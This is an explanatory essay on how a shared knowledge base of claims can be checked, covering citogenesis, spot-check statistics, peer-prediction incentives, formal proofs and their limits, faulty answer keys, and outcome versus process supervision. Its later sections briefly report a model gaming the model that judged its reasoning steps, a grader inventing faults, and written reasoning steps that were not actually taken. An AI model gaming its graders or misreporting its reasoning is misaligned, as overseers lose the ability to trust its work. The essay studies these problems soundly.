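In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old New Yorker, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that it is also called a "Brazilian aardvark". He had made the name up, and he cited no source. About a year later, according to a *New Yorker* account quoted in *The Invention Of The Brazilian Aardvark* (Walsh, 2014), Breves searched for the phrase and found that his edit was still there and that hundreds of other websites now used the name.

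The edit survived for six years. By then, according to The Signpost, the name had appeared in the *Independent*, the *Daily Telegraph* and other newspapers, and in works published by the universities of Chicago and Cambridge. An editor looking for a source to cite for the name could find several respectable ones.

Wikipedia's editors call this *citogenesis*. Johnson expects it to happen faster among AI agents, which may cite a hallucinated entry that has passed review as a validated source.

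Checking sources would not have caught the invented name "Brazilian aardvark" for the coati, because newspapers really did use it. Requiring several sources would not have helped either, since they may all have got the name, directly or indirectly, from one teenager. The Signpost suggests looking for signs that information existed before it appeared on Wikipedia. A search for uses of the name before July 2008 could have exposed the invention, but someone would first have had to doubt a fairly harmless claim.

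### Checking a sample

A community that can't test everything can still find out how accurate its store is. Suppose someone picks 200 entries at random, tests them against the facts and finds that 180 are true. The best estimate of the store's precision is 90 per cent, and the usual 95 per cent confidence interval is:

0.90 ± 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 200) = 0.90 ± 0.04

Precision is probably between 86 and 94 per cent. A sample of 200 entries gives nearly the same margin of error whether the store holds ten thousand entries or a million. Halving that margin requires checking four times as many entries.

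Confirming a high standard of accuracy takes many checks. If all 200 entries checked were true, the false share of the whole knowledge base could still be as high as 1.5 per cent. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one entry in a thousand is false, a checker would have to test about 3,000 entries and find no errors.

The sample also has to be random, which rules out sets like the articles that Wiki Education's detector flagged.

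Checking a sample of entries does little to clean up the knowledge base directly. If 100,000 of a million entries are false, testing 200 entries will find about 20 of the false ones. Spot checks can do more good by giving contributors who know about them a reason to be careful.

### Paying reviewers to agree

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, worked out how often such checks need to happen. Their main example is a class of students who grade one another's essays, some of which a teaching assistant also grades. If students receive a flat reward for essays that nobody checks, careful grading pays when:

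share of work checked ≥ cost of care / (reward for careful work when checked − reward for careless work when checked)

Suppose reviewers have to decide whether entries are true, and half of the entries are. A careful reviewer is right 90 per cent of the time, but she would give up 1 point per entry to avoid the effort. A careless reviewer approves the neatly formatted half of the entries and rejects the rest. If formatting has nothing to do with truth, he is right 50 per cent of the time. When someone tests an entry, a reviewer who got it right earns 10 points, so careful reviewers average 9 points per tested entry and careless ones 5. Careful review is worth the effort if someone tests at least 1/(9 − 5), or a quarter, of the entries.

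It may seem wasteful to pay a flat reward for the other three quarters, when the reviewers could be compared with each other. *Peer prediction* schemes do this by rewarding reviewers according to how their reports relate to other reviewers' reports. In the simplest version, a reviewer earns 10 points for agreeing with a randomly chosen colleague. If nobody tests any entries, the average reward after subtracting the cost of effort is:

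| | Reviewer is careful | Reviewer goes by formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues are careful | 7.2 | 5 |
| Colleagues go by formatting | 4 | 10 |

Whether reviewers are all careful or all careless, none of them has a reason to change. But they all earn more when everyone is careless, because they always agree and never have to read anything.

Spot checks help under this scheme, but they now have to outweigh the reward for agreeing as well as the effort of being careful. Reviewers are better off all being careful than all being careless only if spot checks cover at least 48 per cent of the entries. A single reviewer gains by being the first to take care only if that share reaches 67 per cent. With the flat reward, 25 per cent was enough.

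Gao and colleagues proved that peer prediction can never manage with fewer checks than the flat reward if careless agreement is stable, and pays everyone better than honest work, when effort is free and nobody checks. Under fairly natural assumptions, this was true of every general-purpose scheme they knew of. Their result also depends on four conditions:

- reviewers can all see some cheap feature of an entry, such as its formatting, and use it to coordinate;
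- careful work costs effort;
- the trusted tests are unbiased, and a reviewer who knew that a test was coming would find it worth being careful;
- whoever runs the scheme wants to save on tests but doesn't mind how many points it hands out.

The last condition suits grades and reputation scores better than cash. The theorem describes reviewers' incentives, and reviewers may not follow them. Gao and colleagues cite several experiments in which people reported honestly under peer prediction and one in which they colluded. They also report that the flat-reward method worked well over three years in a large class.

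Johnson's protocol also rewards agreement, and he considers adding peer prediction promising. It would probably be better to score agents on a random sample of tested entries and leave their reputations unchanged otherwise. An agent that remembers nothing between sessions can't respond to either incentive, but the people who train or operate it can.

### When the procedure is the test

In formal mathematics, a small program called the *kernel* can check every entry. A contributor writes a theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean or Rocq, and the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. A rule that admits whatever the kernel accepts is therefore both a procedure and a ground-truth check. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that a language model's hallucinations do no harm here, because the kernel rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

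Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely by itself, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines of Lean, but nobody has to read them all. A reader who trusts Lean's kernel needs only to check that the theorem statement and the definitions it uses correctly express Fermat's claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2.

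Statements about software are much longer. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) report proofs of security properties for the code behind the messaging app Signal. Their agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that describe the desired properties and how the processor works. The kernel cannot detect whether those 26,000 lines describe the wrong property or a processor that doesn't exist.

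People therefore still have to read the statements. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* estimates that a full cryptographic protocol can require auditing a thousand lines of Lean, though the company found this much easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand.

### A proved program with bugs

A proof covers only the property stated in its theorem, as a compression program called lean-zip shows. Ten AI agents wrote it and proved in Lean that if you compress any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompress it, you get the original back. This guarantee is useful, but a program that left the data unchanged would also satisfy the theorem. Checking that the program makes files smaller requires another theorem or a test. lean-zip has other proofs about its compression method, but none about the part that reads ZIP archives.

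In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes had a Claude agent test a program partly verified in Lean with more than 105 million inputs. The agent did not know that any of the code had been verified. It found no memory errors in the verified part, but the unverified archive reader crashed on a 156-byte ZIP file that listed the size of its contents as several exabytes. The agent also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the software that every Lean program needs to run.

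So the proofs held, and both bugs were in code the proofs did not cover. This is a very good result for the verified code, but it also shows that "proved correct" did not apply to the whole program.

In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had escaped notice for years (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The proofs build on existing *fuzz tests*, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any make it fail. A fuzz test can try only some of the possible inputs, whereas a proof covers all of them.

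EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the limits:

- the proofs cover 239 entry points, which are the places where the tests feed data into the libraries;
- each input must be smaller than 64 megabytes;
- the program does one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory, on a model of Linux and a RISC-V processor;
- the program will not crash, misuse memory or fail one of its built-in checks, but it may have other bugs.

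Within those limits, the guarantee is far stronger than any amount of testing could provide. But a save command that silently replaced the wrong file would still satisfy the guarantee, because nothing would crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes such *logic bugs*, in which software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should work. Automated tools rarely detect them, and nobody can prove that a program obeys a rule that hasn't been written down.

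Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about such proofs but is little reassured when a system is called "formally verified", because people use the term to mean different things. A knowledge base could avoid this confusion by storing the exact statement the kernel accepted, along with its limits, instead of a label.

### When the answer key is wrong

Outside mathematics, the reference used to check claims may itself contain mistakes. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics from experts who had already solved them. They converted the experts' answers into hard-to-guess numbers and compared these with the answers of five AI agents.

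The best agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, at first appeared to have got several problems wrong. The researchers consulted the experts who had set those problems and found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. In each of these cases, the agent's answer matched the corrected solution. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

Two other problems turned out to be ambiguous because their wording left open which of several conventions to use. Chandra and colleagues changed the answer key to accept the conventions the agents had chosen, and warned that they may have missed other ambiguities.

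Errors in an answer key matter more as agents improve. Suppose a key is wrong on 3 per cent of questions, and an agent's mistakes are unrelated to the key's. An agent that is right 80 per cent of the time will be right in about 11 per cent of its disagreements with the key, but one that is right 99 per cent of the time will be right in about 75 per cent of them. Anyone who counted every disagreement as the second agent's error would mostly be marking correct answers wrong. Training an agent on such a key would also teach it the key's mistakes.

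Rechecking every disagreement, as the physicists did, corrects many of these errors, but it cannot reveal cases where the agent and the answer key are wrong in the same way. Such cases should be rare when the answer is a long number and the expert worked alone. They are more likely when the agent and the expert relied on the same paper, or when the expert used a similar AI model to write the solution. Some of the experts in this study used AI tools.

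### Facts that change and claims without a test

A claim can also pass a perfect test and become false later. If 2 per cent of the true entries in a store go out of date each year and nobody updates them, 18 per cent of them will be false after ten years. An entry about a save command should therefore include the version tested and the test date. "Version 4 gave no warning in May 2026" will stay true when version 5 comes out.

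By contrast, the false entry about the Brazilian aardvark helped to make its own claim true. Breves's claim that people call the coati a Brazilian aardvark was false when he wrote it, but some people now do. Wiktionary's *Brazilian aardvark* lists later uses of the name, including a local newspaper's 2013 headline about a coati on the loose in the English town of Marlow. This can happen with claims about names and reputations, but not with claims about bridges or dukes.

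For other claims, people do not agree on what would count as a test. Chandra and colleagues think that current agents lack physicists' "taste" in problems and tend to focus on details that people would find uninteresting. They say they cannot quantify this and that other researchers may have had different experiences. Physicists only partly agree about which problems are interesting, so there is no agreed standard for judging the agents' choices.

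One solution is to store a related claim that somebody can check. "Agents choose dull problems" could become "in a blind comparison, 30 physicists preferred the problems that people had chosen". This is often an improvement, but it replaces the original claim with one about physicists' preferences. The physicists could all prefer fashionable problems and be wrong about which ones matter.

Spot checks run into the same difficulty. In a peer-graded class, the "ground truth" about an essay is a teaching assistant's opinion of it. The theory allows that opinion to be noisy but not biased. If all the assistants like long words, students will learn to reward long words, and more spot checks by the same assistants will make this worse.

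### Marking the steps or the answer

When a result is hard to test, people can sometimes check the steps that led to it instead. Researchers who train language models have compared the two approaches for several years, usually on mathematics, where both steps and answers are fairly easy to judge. *Outcome supervision* rewards a model for a correct final answer, while *process supervision* rewards it for each correct step.

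In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared training models with feedback on final answers and with feedback on each step of the reasoning. The two methods produced similar numbers of correct answers to school maths problems, and feedback on final answers needed less human labelling. But getting the reasoning right as well required feedback on the steps, or a second model that had learned to imitate such feedback. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used about 800,000 human judgments of individual steps to train a model that chose among many attempted solutions to harder problems. It chose a correct solution 78 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a model trained only on final answers.

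By 2025 outcome supervision had become much more successful. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of its R1 model, with automatic rewards based mainly on whether its answers were correct, and R1-Zero's accuracy on a maths competition rose from 16 to 71 per cent. DeepSeek had also tried rewarding individual steps, but found it hard to define a step or to judge automatically whether one was correct. When it used a model to judge the steps, the model being trained could game that judge.

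Rewarding a model for correct final answers doesn't work for proofs, because the question already states the conclusion. For DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, DeepSeek therefore trained one model to grade the reasoning in another's proofs. The grader could give a bad proof the right mark but invent the faults it listed, so DeepSeek added a check on whether those faults were real.

The 2026 findings from Gritta and colleagues and from Google give reasons to be cautious about checking either answers or written steps. A right answer may come from a shortcut, and someone may write down a step for a grader that they didn't take.

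How much a reviewer of a shared knowledge base needs to check depends mainly on how easily a contributor could guess the right answer. Chandra and colleagues could mark only the final numbers because a guess would almost never match them. But an agent that guesses "yes" or "no" when asked whether a command gives a warning will be right half the time, so a reviewer should ask for the test's output and preferably run the test again.
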